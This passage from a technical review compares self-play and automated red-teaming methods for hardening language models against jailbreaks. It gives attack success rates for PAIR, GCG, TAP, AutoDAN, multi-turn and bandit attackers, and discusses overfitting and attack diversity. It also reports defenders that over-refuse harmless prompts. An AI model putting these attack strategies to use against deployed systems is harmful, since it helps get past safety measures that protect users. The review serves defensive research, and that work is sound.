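| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
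| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

The headline reduction in attack success rate (ASR) of up to 95% comes from plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where ASR was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On the four sets of prompts with jailbreak wording, ASR typically fell by a third to a half on the Qwen models and by 44% to 68% on ordinary Llama.

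The adaptive tests covered only the Qwen models. Training lowered PAIR's success rate from 22–31% to 11–19%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on most harmful requests after training. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% against the 3B model, from 88% to 80% against the 7B and from 76% to 66% against the 14B. The test used only 50 requests, so chance could explain the improvements in the 7B and 14B models.

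Refusals rose only slightly, except on the Llama model that had started with none. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The models became worse at following precise instructions, such as limits on length or format. The share of prompts on which the four ordinary models met every instruction fell by six to nine percentage points. Models trained only as defenders declined about as much, so the decline probably comes from the training in general and not from self-play.

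Mixing ordinary conversation into training also made the 14B model better at conversation but easier to attack. Without it, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 27.2% of the time instead of 37.2%, but the model's conversation win rate was only 21.0%. Private reasoning mattered most for Llama. After self-play with neither private reasoning nor added conversation, ordinary Llama answered only 52.8% of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts. Private reasoning raised this to 85.2%, and adding conversation as well raised it to 93.6%.

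Liu and colleagues also trained models only as defenders, on fixed prompts, to test whether the learning attacker helped. Both versions in the next table include the added conversation.

| Model | WildJailbreak, defender only | WildJailbreak, self-play | HarmBench, defender only | HarmBench, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
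| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Self-play helped most on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds. Results on HarmBench were mixed, and on DAN, a set of human-written jailbreaks, self-play did very slightly worse on all four models. The defender-only models also seem to have trained only on plainly worded requests. If so, the comparison can't separate the benefit of training against a learning attacker from the benefit of training on any jailbreaks at all.

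Circuit Breakers, an older defence, did better than self-play on some of these tests. On ordinary Llama, it cut the attack success rate to 10.5% on HarmBench jailbreaks and 5.0% on DAN, compared with 13.8% and 21.3% for self-play, and it did not make the model worse at conversation. It did worse than self-play on WildJailbreak and had little effect on Qwen. However, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack had already defeated it on every HarmBench request.

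### Does a shared model hold back its own attacker?

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, a critique from May, raised two objections to Self-RedTeam.

They point out that always refusing can be an equilibrium of the simplified game. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious requests, for which no safe answer earns more than a refusal. The defender can then do no better than refuse, and the attacker can't push the defender's reward below zero. An ideal defender, which would also answer harmless requests well, gets zero against this attacker too. If training reached such an equilibrium, the reward wouldn't favor the useful defender over one that always refuses.

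This objection is correct about the theorem, which guarantees safety but not usefulness. It is much weaker against the training, where half the seeds are harmless. A defender that always refused would earn 0 on those prompts and could earn 2 by answering them, so always refusing isn't an equilibrium there. Excessive refusal can still develop in practice, as it did in Llama without private reasoning.

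La Malfa and colleagues also object that a model playing both roles will tend to agree with itself, which they call self-consistency. The two roles have opposite goals but share weights, so every update that improves the defender also changes the attacker. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. They argue that the model therefore learns to avoid attacks it can already handle instead of finding stronger ones, and settles into a compromise in which both roles are weak.

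Whether the attacker and defender roles interfere enough to matter when one model plays both has to be settled by experiment, because the mathematical analysis doesn't establish it. The analysis defines the attacker's objective as exactly minus the defender's, so a small step that improves the defender must lower the attacker's score. The same would happen with two separate models, because the game is zero-sum, and an attacker with its own weights would also learn to drop attacks that fail. The analysis also leaves out the different instructions that the model receives in each role, although a large network can learn to behave differently under different instructions.

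There is some evidence that the attacker and defender roles interfere when one model plays both. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, when playing the attacker, refused 25.3% of the requests to rewrite a prompt, while the Qwen models refused at most 0.11%. The researchers attribute Llama's refusals to its general tendency to refuse, which carried over into the attacker's role. They still prefer a shared model because it needs less memory and because they want a model to find its own weaknesses instead of adapting to an outside attacker's habits. They also note that Llama's defence improved despite the refusals.

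La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS) as a remedy. It freezes the original model and trains two small add-ons, one for the attacker and one for the defender, so updating one doesn't change the other. For the 14B model, each full training run took five hours on three GPUs and updated about 250 million weights, roughly 2% of the model's size.

Each attacker rewrote 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. Against the original Qwen models, the ABS attackers succeeded on 35% of requests at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for the Self-RedTeam attackers. When each attacker faced the other system's defender, ABS succeeded on 17% at 3B and 18% at 7B, and Self-RedTeam on 6% at both sizes. All four differences are larger than chance would normally produce.

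The ABS attackers were therefore stronger, but the reason is less clear. Their prompts averaged about 230 to 250 tokens, compared with 60 to 90 for Self-RedTeam. At 3B, according to GPT-5.4's analysis, the Self-RedTeam attacker often gave advice on improving the prompt instead of writing an attack. ABS also trained different parts of the model at higher learning rates. Training two full copies with Self-RedTeam's own settings would isolate the effect of sharing weights, but it would take roughly twice the memory.

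If a weak attacker had held Self-RedTeam's defender back, ABS should also produce safer defenders. It did so clearly only on the smallest model.

| Model | WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam | WildJailbreak, ABS | HarmBench, Self-RedTeam | HarmBench, ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.5% | 72.1% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6% | 75.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.1% | 70.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |

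A stronger training partner did not reliably produce a safer defender. At 14B parameters, ABS did worse on four of the five measures of attack success rate. La Malfa and colleagues describe the results on larger models as comparable and acknowledge that ABS training sometimes collapses into nonsense.

Self-RedTeam's scores in this table are also much worse than those its developers reported. On the 7B model, Liu and colleagues measured a fall from 86.4% to 48.9% on WildJailbreak, while La Malfa and colleagues measured one from 89.7% to 72.6%. Wen and colleagues, who used a different judge, found a fall from 70.1% to 44.2%. All three groups found an improvement, but its size ranged from 17.1 to 37.5 percentage points.

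### MAGIC: two separate models

Wen and colleagues also argue that opposite goals conflict when they share weights, and MAGIC uses two complete models. Training alternates between them. While the attacker is frozen, the defender writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The defender is then frozen while the attacker writes several versions of each request and learns in the same way.

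Before the game, Wen and colleagues trained a Llama attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, with reasoning generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without this training, the attacker refused too many of its assignments. During the game, it began to combine methods, for example by adding a change of language to a role play.

On Qwen2.5 7B, MAGIC lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam, and on HarmBench jailbreaks to 5.5%, compared with 23.7%. But Qwen3Guard judged these tests and had also supplied the rewards in MAGIC's training, whereas Self-RedTeam had trained with WildGuard. MAGIC's defender may have learned to produce responses that Qwen3Guard in particular rates as safe.

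A separate test used GPT-4o as the judge and attacks designed by other researchers. MAGIC still led, by smaller margins.

| Attack on Qwen2.5 7B | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

Wen and colleagues report that the contest between the two models gradually stabilised, and they call the result an equilibrium. Under their theorem, no prompt would produce an unsafe answer at equilibrium, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on more than half of the requests. The defender had become hard for its own attacker to beat, which is a much weaker result than being safe against every prompt.

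MAGIC differs from Self-RedTeam in its judge, its training algorithm and its attacker's head start, so its better results aren't evidence for using separate models in particular. Its ablations are better evidence of the effect of an attacker that keeps learning. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the defender on plain requests with no attacker, and another against an attacker that had received the head start but was then frozen.

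| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | WildJailbreak ASR | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered | Ordinary harmless prompts answered | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker (MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Both simpler versions had a lower ASR than MAGIC, so a comparison based on ASR alone would have ranked MAGIC last of the three. The version with no attacker achieved its lower ASR by refusing half of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious. The one with a frozen attacker refused more harmless prompts of both types and became worse at conversation. In this experiment, the learning attacker helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones but did not reduce the number of successful attacks.

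### Safety Self-Play: relearning from past failures

A defender that trains only on the latest attacks may forget how to resist earlier ones. Safety Self-Play, the method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by storing failures and returning to them later. As in Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each answer from 1, a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, full compliance with the harmful request. The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4 and the attacker's is (score − 1)/4, so the two add up to 1.

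All 5,000 training goals are harmful and a refusal earns the defender the full reward, so the rewards don't discourage it from refusing every request. La Malfa and colleagues' objection to Self-RedTeam therefore applies more directly to this design.

Safety Self-Play keeps two pools of failures, one of goals for which the attacker found no good attack and one of attack prompts that the defender handled badly. It chooses what to replay with a version of the UCB rule, giving each item the priority

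(1 − r̄ᵢ) + c √(ln N / (nᵢ + 1))

where r̄ᵢ is the latest reward on item i and nᵢ is the number of times the system has replayed it. The first term is high for failures, whereas a bandit attacker's score is high for successes. The second is the usual exploration bonus. With c = 1 and N = 100, an attack that still defeats the defender completely after nine replays has a priority of 1.68. A new one with a reward of 0.5 has a priority of 2.65, so it comes first.

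After each replay, the new reward replaces the old one rather than being averaged with it, which suits a defender that keeps changing. An item leaves the pool once its reward reaches a set threshold. Wang and colleagues define N as the number of items in the pool in one place and as the total number of replays in another. The priority of a neglected item keeps rising only under the second definition.

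RedCoder, an automated attacker for models that write code, also keeps material from its games, but uses it to help the attacker. Models play attacker and defender to build a collection of tactics, and an attacker trained afterwards draws on that collection in its conversations.

On Qwen2.5 7B, Safety Self-Play reduced GCG's success rate from 85.2% to 1.7% and PAIR's from 80.4% to 2.4%. ACE-Safety, the best of the nine other defences in the main comparison, reduced them to 2.5% and 3.1%. On Vicuna 7B the two defences performed about equally, with Safety Self-Play better against PAIR and slightly worse against GCG. These tests compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the UCB rule adds to replaying failures at random.

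The nine defences don't include Self-RedTeam or MAGIC, and the published figures can't be used to rank these two methods and Safety Self-Play, because the three studies report very different attack success rates before training. On Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 80.4% to 2.4% with Safety Self-Play, from 30.5% to 18.5% with Self-RedTeam and from 44.4% to 25.3% with MAGIC.

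## Overfitting to the opponent

An attacker or defender that trains against a single opponent can overfit, learning things that hold only for that opponent. For example, an attacker may learn one defender's quirks, or a defender may learn to block only the attacks it has already seen. A pair that trains together may also improve steadily against each other while both stay weak against outsiders. The success rate between training partners doesn't show any of these failures, so a developer has to test with opponents that took no part in the training.

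### Reading a table of attackers against defenders

The table below gives invented attack success rates (ASR) for four attackers and four defenders. The specialist attacker trained against the original model. The developer then trained the patched model to resist the specialist's attacks. The self-play attacker and defender began as the untrained attacker and the original model, then trained against each other. The outside attacker and defender took no part in this training.

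| Invented ASR | Original model | Patched model | Self-play defender | Outside defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 30% | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| Specialist | 80% | 5% | 35% | 32% |
| Self-play attacker | 50% | 40% | 10% | 31% |
| Outside attacker | 60% | 58% | 57% | 60% |

The specialist has overfitted to the original model. It scores 50 points higher than the untrained attacker against that model, but only 2 points higher against the outside defender. The untrained attacker is needed as a baseline because some defenders are easier to attack than others. If the outside defender had been very weak, the specialist could have scored higher against it than against the original model and still have overfitted.

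The patched model has overfitted as a defender. Its training lowered the specialist's success rate from 80% to 5%, but lowered the outside attacker's only from 60% to 58%.

Overfitting is harder to diagnose in the self-play pair, because the attacker and defender each look better when tested on the other. The attacker now succeeds against the original model 50% of the time, up from 30%, and the defender has reduced that attacker's success rate to 10%. Against other opponents, neither has improved by more than 3 percentage points.

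A real table needs many attempts in each cell. With 200, the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 60% is about 10 percentage points.

### Attackers that trained on one or two defenders

As a control for Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker and kept the defender frozen. The attacker converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the requests it had to rewrite were about something else. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics and put 86.3% of them under a single one. In self-play, where the defender kept learning to resist successful attacks, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The attacker was also supposed to keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, but with a frozen defender it did so in only about 60% of its rewrites.

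This attacker had narrowed to one tactic, but that doesn't necessarily mean it had overfitted, since the tactic might work on every model. The only way to find out is to test it on other defenders.

Zymet and colleagues ran such a test with their bandit, which chooses combinations of harmful requests and tactics. They trained it on one model for 10,000 trials, then used it on another for 5,000 trials without retraining.

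| Attacker | ASR on Mistral 7B | ASR on Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| Cautious bandit, trained on the other model | 31.2% | 18.4% |
| Cautious bandit, trained on this model | 36.3% | 15.5% |
| Aggressive bandit, trained on the other model | 55.5% | 25.4% |
| Aggressive bandit, trained on this model | 56.7% | 45.0% |

The transferred bandits beat random combination every time, so much of what they had learned was not specific to one model. By Zymet and colleagues' measure, the aggressive bandit kept 98% of its ASR when it moved from Llama to Mistral and 56% when it moved from Mistral to Llama. That measure includes ASR that random combination would have achieved anyway. Without that share, the bandit kept 96% and 46% of its gain over random combination, respectively.

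Even the 96% is probably too high. The same-model rates are averages over all of training, including early trials before the bandit had learned much, whereas the transferred bandits had finished training. This may be why the cautious bandit from Mistral did better on Llama than the one trained on Llama. The aggressive bandit also explored less when training on Llama than on Mistral. A bandit trained on Mistral with the Llama exploration setting was succeeding about 78% of the time by the end of its run, well above the transferred bandit's 55.5%.

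Horal and colleagues tested whether training an attacker against a second model helps it generalise. They used Red-DAT, one of RedTWIZ's seven attacks, in which a small trained network steers a language model through a conversation with the defender. They trained one version on conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, a second on a mixture of Llama and Claude 3 Haiku conversations, and a third on Llama first and then Haiku. The table gives the ASR without steering and how many percentage points each version added. The other two defenders in the table were not used in training.

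| Defender | ASR without steering | Gain, Llama only | Gain, Llama and Haiku mixed | Gain, Llama, then Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.25% | +1.25 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.50% | +3.75 | +4.75 | +5.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.75% | +2.50 | +5.25 | −1.50 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 75.25% | +0.50 | +2.25 | +0.50 |

Horal and colleagues conclude that training on the mixture made the attacker more robust and transferable. That attacker gained an average of 3.3 points over the unsteered one, compared with 2.0 for the attacker trained on Llama alone. The rates move in steps of a quarter of a point, which suggests 400 conversations per cell. At that sample size the margin of error is about 3 points, so the 1.3-point difference is well within it. The Llama-only attacker also shows no sign of overfitting to Llama, because it gained less there than on the two Claude models.

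How hard the training target is to attack may matter more than the number of targets. Another RedTWIZ attack evolves prompts against one model, and Horal and colleagues sent those prompts unchanged to other models. Prompts evolved against Llama succeeded 73.7% of the time on Llama but only 12.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the same prompt writer worked against Claude, its prompts succeeded 26.0% or 33.5% of the time on Claude, depending on the judge that guided the search, and 71.7% or 78.3% on Llama. The Llama-based search used a different judge from either of these, so the target may not explain the whole difference. The bandit results show the same pattern, since more of the gain carried over from the resistant model to the weaker one than in the other direction.

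Whether tailoring is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A developer repairing one model needs an attacker that exploits that model's peculiarities, but an attacker trained on one model distorts a ranking of several. In the invented table, the specialist makes the outside defender look far safer than the original model, although the untrained and outside attackers succeed equally often against both. A fair ranking needs either attackers that trained on none of the models or a new attacker for each model, all trained on the same budget.

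### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which both sides kept changing. Five university teams built automated attackers, and five others each hardened the same 8-billion-parameter coding model. In each of three tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations of up to five prompts with every defender, without knowing which team had built it. An attack succeeded if a code analyser found that the defender had written insecure Python code, or if at least two of three human experts judged that it had helped with a cyberattack.

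The organisers multiplied each attacker's ASR by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were, to discourage attackers from repeating one kind of attack. They also multiplied each defender's safety score by the fourth power of its usefulness, so a model that lost 10% of its usefulness lost about a third of its points. This discouraged defenders from raising their safety scores by making their models less useful.

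RedTWIZ scored 27.83%, 34.93% and 12.29% in the three tournaments. It had four strategies and no planner in the first, seven strategies and a planner in the second, and an additional planner for choosing topics in the third. Its score fell in the third tournament even though its designers were still improving it. Horal and colleagues attribute the fall partly to more resilient defenders.

The scores alone can't separate the two sides' contributions. Let S(a, d) be the score of attacker version a against defender versions d. Then the change from the second tournament to the third is

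S(a₃, d₃) − S(a₂, d₂) = [S(a₃, d₃) − S(a₂, d₃)] + [S(a₂, d₃) − S(a₂, d₂)]

The left side is −22.64 points. The first bracket is the effect of changing the attacker, and the second is the effect of changing the defenders. Calculating either one requires S(a₂, d₃), the old attacker's score against the new defenders, but the tournaments did not include that pairing. Frozen copies of every entry would have made it possible to measure that score. Even then, the split would depend on which side one changes first, since the new attacker may be better suited to the new defenders than to the old ones.

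The rise from the first tournament to the second is also hard to interpret. For the second, the organisers added 200 unscored conversations per match-up so that attackers could probe each defender before the scored ones. RedTWIZ's successes in getting help with cyberattacks fell from 179 to 75, while its successes in getting insecure code rose from 103 to 287. Some of that shift may come from the labelling, because the experts judged only conversations in which the analyser had found no insecure code.

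The third tournament's results show how much a defender's record depended on which attacker it faced. The table gives ASR before the adjustment for variety, with attackers and defenders numbered by final rank.

| Attacker | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.5% | 65.5% | 38.5% | 61.5% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 18.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 60.5% |
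| 3 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 22.5% | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| 5 (RedTWIZ) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 39.5% |

Defender 2 stopped almost everything from three of the attackers but lost to the top one in nearly two-thirds of their conversations. Without that attacker, it would have ranked first. An overfitted defender would produce this pattern, but so would one attacker that was simply much better than the rest. Nearly all of the top attacker's successes were insecure code, which a defence trained to recognise malicious requests would do little to prevent. Its adjusted score was 55.86%, so RedTWIZ's 12.29% doesn't mean that the defenders had become hard to attack in general. (Defender 3's rates are inflated, because 119 of its 250 losses were apparently technical failures.)

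Team rankings varied widely between tournaments. Sahai and colleagues believe this happened because defenders trained on the attacks from earlier rounds, so the most successful attackers gave them the most to learn from. RedTWIZ's drop from second place to fifth fits that explanation. The format also gave teams a reason to hold back their best methods. The organisers suggest holding tournaments more often, or continuously, and ranking teams by weighted averages.

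They also report that the defenders became consistently safer. Yet attackers won 31.2% of all 5,000 conversations in the first tournament, 32.7% in the second and 26.8% in the third. Cases of help with cyberattacks fell from 587 to 237 and then to 178, while cases of insecure code rose from 967 to 1,378 and then fell to 1,039. Attackers had shifted their attention to insecure code, so better defense doesn't fully explain the drop in help with cyberattacks.

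A defender can also overfit to the test of its usefulness by refusing anything that resembles an attack while answering plainly worded harmless requests. After the second tournament, the organisers began disguising harmless coding problems with jailbreak techniques that the attackers had used, but struggled to keep up with new techniques. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the second year assigns part of this work to the attacking teams, who are scored on how human-like their simulated harmless users are and on the usefulness of the applications those users build.

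### Defences that trained on known attacks

He, Wang and colleagues argue in a June 2026 study that training on generated attacks fails when the attacks cover too few strategies. They trained Qwen3-4B on fixed prompt-injection templates and on the output of a reinforcement-learning attacker, which had concentrated on two templates. The model improved against the kinds of attack in its training data, but on one family of attacks kept out of training, the attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

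The averages are less discouraging. Across the unseen fixed attacks, ASR fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Chance could explain the rise for the one family if that result comes from the usual 420 test cases. The defender had apparently learned something general, but its task completion rate without an attack fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

The defender's robustness depended on what it learned to check as well as on the variety of attacks it met. When He, Wang and colleagues also added reasoning to the training, so that the model checked whether its next action served the user's task, ASR on the unseen fixed attacks fell to 4.2%, and the adaptive search succeeded on 27.5% of cases.

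They tested the value of variety more directly by rewarding the attacker for strategies that earlier attacks didn't cover. They divided the attacker's training into five phases, trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on a type of attack kept out of training. From the first phase to the last, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. These trends support the argument, but the reward's benefit is uncertain because the rate with the reward started 30 points higher and ended only 5 points lower.

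Self-RedTeam's defender-only control shows a wider gap between training and testing. Liu and colleagues report that defenders trained on fixed prompts quickly became almost perfectly harmless on them, but jailbreaks from WildJailbreak still succeeded about half the time against the 14-billion-parameter version. Self-play narrowed this gap and also helped against attackers not used in training. The success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that optimises its prompts, fell from 55.5% to 33.6% on the 7B model, but only from 51.8% to 45.2% on the 3B. These gains were much smaller than the defender's near-perfect record against its own self-play partner would suggest.

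### Cycling, forgetting and their remedies

Self-play can also cycle through the same attacks. Suppose an attacker relies on role play until the defender learns to resist it, then switches to hypothetical framings, and later to translation. If the defender loses its resistance to role play while learning to resist translation, the attacker can go back to role play and start again. The defender overcomes the latest attack in each round, which looks like progress, but after many rounds it may be no safer than at the start.

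A developer can detect this by saving a copy of the attacker from each round and testing the newest defender against all of them. If the success rate of role play had fallen to 10% and is now 60%, the defender has lost its earlier resistance to it.

The most direct remedy is to keep training on old opponents. Safety Self-Play does this by replaying saved attack prompts. Saved attackers would be a harder test than saved prompts because they could write new attacks of the same type, but running them takes more computing power.

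He, Wang and colleagues instead avoid cycling by training the attacker against a frozen model, then training the defender on an archive of every attack that worked. Because the attacker never responds to the defender during training, it can't return to an old tactic that the defender has forgotten, but its attacks also never adapt to what the defender has learned. The finished defence still held up well in their own tests, where six adaptive attacks succeeded in an average of 2.9% of cases against one model and 3.8% against the other.

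Another remedy is to train against a population of different opponents at once, so that a change that helps against one but hurts against the others brings little reward. The Red-DAT experiment tested this on a small scale from the attacker's side. The attacker trained on Llama and Haiku together averaged 64.8% over the four defenders, and the one trained on them in turn averaged 62.6%. The second attacker gained most on Haiku, which it trained on last, and nothing on Llama, which it trained on first. This pattern is consistent with forgetting, although the differences are again within the margin of error.

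Learning from varied opponents also has limits, because it prepares a defender only for attackers that resemble them. Defenders in the Nova challenge could learn from the attacks of five different teams, but the top attacker in the third tournament still won 58.7% of its conversations.

Developers therefore also need attackers that they keep out of training. In the Nova finals, eight human experts working in pairs attacked the defenders by hand. Once a developer retrains the model to fix what a held-out attacker found, that attacker is no longer held out, and the next test needs a different one.

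## How much of the failure space an attacker reaches

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know how many different things are wrong with it, and an attack success rate (ASR) doesn't count them. Suppose that one strategy succeeds on 90% of attempts but exposes only two types of failure, equally often. A second strategy succeeds on 20% of attempts, and its successes are spread evenly over 40 types. After 100 attempts, the first has produced about 90 successes and 2 types. The second has produced about 20 successes, and the expected number of types among them is

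40 × [1 − (1 − 1/40)²⁰] ≈ 16

where the bracket is the chance that a given type appears at least once in 20 successes.

An ordinary bandit algorithm settles on the first strategy because it gets the same reward for every success, even when the type of failure is already known. Ten attempts with that strategy would almost certainly have exposed both failure types, and the other 90 added nothing to the list of things to fix.

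Zymet and colleagues got a similar result with a bandit that chose combinations of harmful requests and jailbreak tactics. The table shows what each attacker found in 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B.

| | Random combination | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
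| Average similarity of the requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

The aggressive bandit had nearly three times as many successes as the cautious one, but they came from fewer requests. It had five times as many successes as random combination, but from only 22% more requests. It was far ahead of both in the number of tactics, so which attacker reached furthest depends on whether the tester counts successes, requests or tactics. The rankings on all three counts were the same for the two other target models, but on those models the cautious bandit's requests were slightly less similar to one another than those of random combination.

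### What the diversity measures count

For a developer, two failures are of the same type if one fix would remove both. Researchers can't tell this from the text of an attack, so they use proxies that are easier to compute.

The most common measure of attack diversity is embedding similarity. A text encoder turns each attack into a list of numbers, and the measure averages the similarity between these lists over all pairs of attacks. Suppose that attacks of the same type have a similarity of 1 and attacks of different types a similarity of 0. If a share pᵢ of the attacks belongs to type i, the average over a large set is Σ pᵢ². Two equally common types give 0.5, 20 give 0.05 and 40 give 0.025. Doubling the number of types from 20 to 40 therefore lowers the average by only 0.025, and adding one attack of a new type to a thousand familiar ones barely changes it.

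An average over a whole run can also hide a trend. Against Mistral 7B, the requests in the aggressive bandit's first 500 successes had an average similarity of 0.147, about the same as the cautious bandit's. By the end of the run, the aggressive bandit's average had risen to 0.332, while the cautious bandit's had stayed below 0.16.

Liu and colleagues used embedding similarity to compare Self-RedTeam's attacker with one trained against a frozen defender, and report that self-play made attacks 17.8% more diverse. Most of this gap seems to come from the second attacker losing diversity during training, which self-play prevented. On their diversity scale, an untrained attacker scored 0.832 and the self-play attacker 0.866, only 4% higher. If the 17.8% refers to the same scale, the attacker trained against the frozen defender scored about 0.73, well below the untrained one.

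As further evidence that the attacks were new, Liu and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. It rose from 8.6 to between 20 and 25 after self-play. (They attribute the 8.6 to the attacker with the frozen defender in their main text, but to the untrained attacker in their appendix.) High perplexity shows that the original model would seldom have written these attacks, but an old trick in odd wording would also score high, so the measure doesn't show that the attacks exploit a new weakness.

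Entropy measures how evenly attacks are spread over a list of strategies. If a share pᵢ of attacks uses strategy i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and 2ᴴ is the effective number of strategies, meaning the number that would give the same entropy if the attacker used them all equally often. In GPT-4o's classification of Liu and colleagues' attacks into 35 tactics, self-play had an entropy of 2.20, or 4.6 effective tactics, compared with 0.90, or 1.9, for the attacker that had narrowed on a frozen defender. On harmless seed prompts alone, the gap was smaller, at 2.29 to 1.71.

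The effective number depends on both how many tactics an attacker used and how evenly it used them. Self-play's is higher entirely because it spread its attacks much more evenly, not because it used more tactics. Five tactics account for about 99% of the self-play attacks, which leaves room for at most two more, or seven in total. The other attacker's published shares and entropy imply that it used at least seven. Neither attacker used most of the 35 tactics.

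Ziakas and colleagues also report entropy, on a scale where 1 means the attacker used all ten styles equally. Adding the bandit to Red-Bandit's trained prompt writers lowered entropy from 0.98 to 0.67, which is equivalent to using about 4.7 styles equally instead of 9.5. They mark lower entropy as better, which makes sense if the aim is to find a model's weakest point quickly, but a developer interested in coverage would want higher entropy.

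The two entropy results and Liu and colleagues' similarity measure cover all attacks, including those that failed, so an attacker can score well on them without exposing any safety failures. Zymet and colleagues measured only successful attacks, which is closer to what a developer needs.

Unique requests are simple to count, but the count depends on the size of the pool. Random combination draws from 50,500 requests, so it hardly ever repeats one. Its 876 successes used 864 different requests, and that number would be much the same if half the pool consisted of paraphrases.

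Clustering deals with paraphrases by grouping attacks whose embeddings are close together. Zymet and colleagues found 14 clusters among the cautious bandit's successful requests to Llama 3 70B. The largest were mental health (24% of successes) and fraud and cybercrime (18%). The aggressive bandit had three times as many successes, which formed 24 clusters. Zymet and colleagues describe the extra clusters as finer divisions of a comparable range of harms, so the higher count doesn't show wider coverage. They also set the minimum cluster size to 15, so a kind of failure that turned up fewer than 15 times could not form its own cluster. The method therefore leaves out the rare failures that a search for coverage is supposed to find.

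### Whether distance in meaning marks a separate weakness

All of this matters only if attacks that differ in meaning tend to exploit different weaknesses. Zymet and colleagues' bandit provides some indirect evidence that they do. It learned faster with an encoder that places similar texts close together, which would not have helped if an attack's success had nothing to do with its meaning. Attacks that are close in meaning therefore seem to tend to succeed or fail together.

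Attacks that are far apart in meaning can have the same cause. If the same fictional framing gets both a request for a fake credit repair letter and one for false medical advice past the model's refusals, one repair might stop both. Attacks with the same meaning can also need separate repairs. A good multilingual encoder would place an English request and its translation close together, but the model may need separate training to refuse each.

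A developer could test whether attacks that differ in meaning exploit different weaknesses by training the defender to resist one cluster of attacks and measuring how often attacks from the other clusters still work. Clusters whose attacks also stop working share a weakness with the first, and the rest exploit different ones. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zymet and colleagues did this. He, Wang and colleagues came close in their prompt-injection study, where training on known attacks lowered the average success rate of unseen attacks but not that of one family. However, they did not compare this result with distance in meaning. Until someone does that comparison, a diversity score is best read as a description of the attacks, and only loosely as a count of a model's weaknesses.

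### Searching for variety

An attacker that earns its reward from success alone will repeat what works, so several designs change the reward or the rules.

The simplest way to increase variety is to remove successes once the attacker has found them, as Zymet and colleagues' system does. But the system blocks only the exact combination of request and tactic, so the bandit can use the same request again with any of about 13,000 other tactics. Against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive bandit averaged more than four successes per request that succeeded at least once. Giving the bandit three tactics per prompt instead of one increased variety more. Against Llama 3.3 70B, with the same exploration setting, this change cut successes from 5,579 to 3,711 but raised the number of different requests from 1,900 to 2,725. The average similarity of the requests fell from 0.240 to 0.170, close to the 0.159 for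 random combination.

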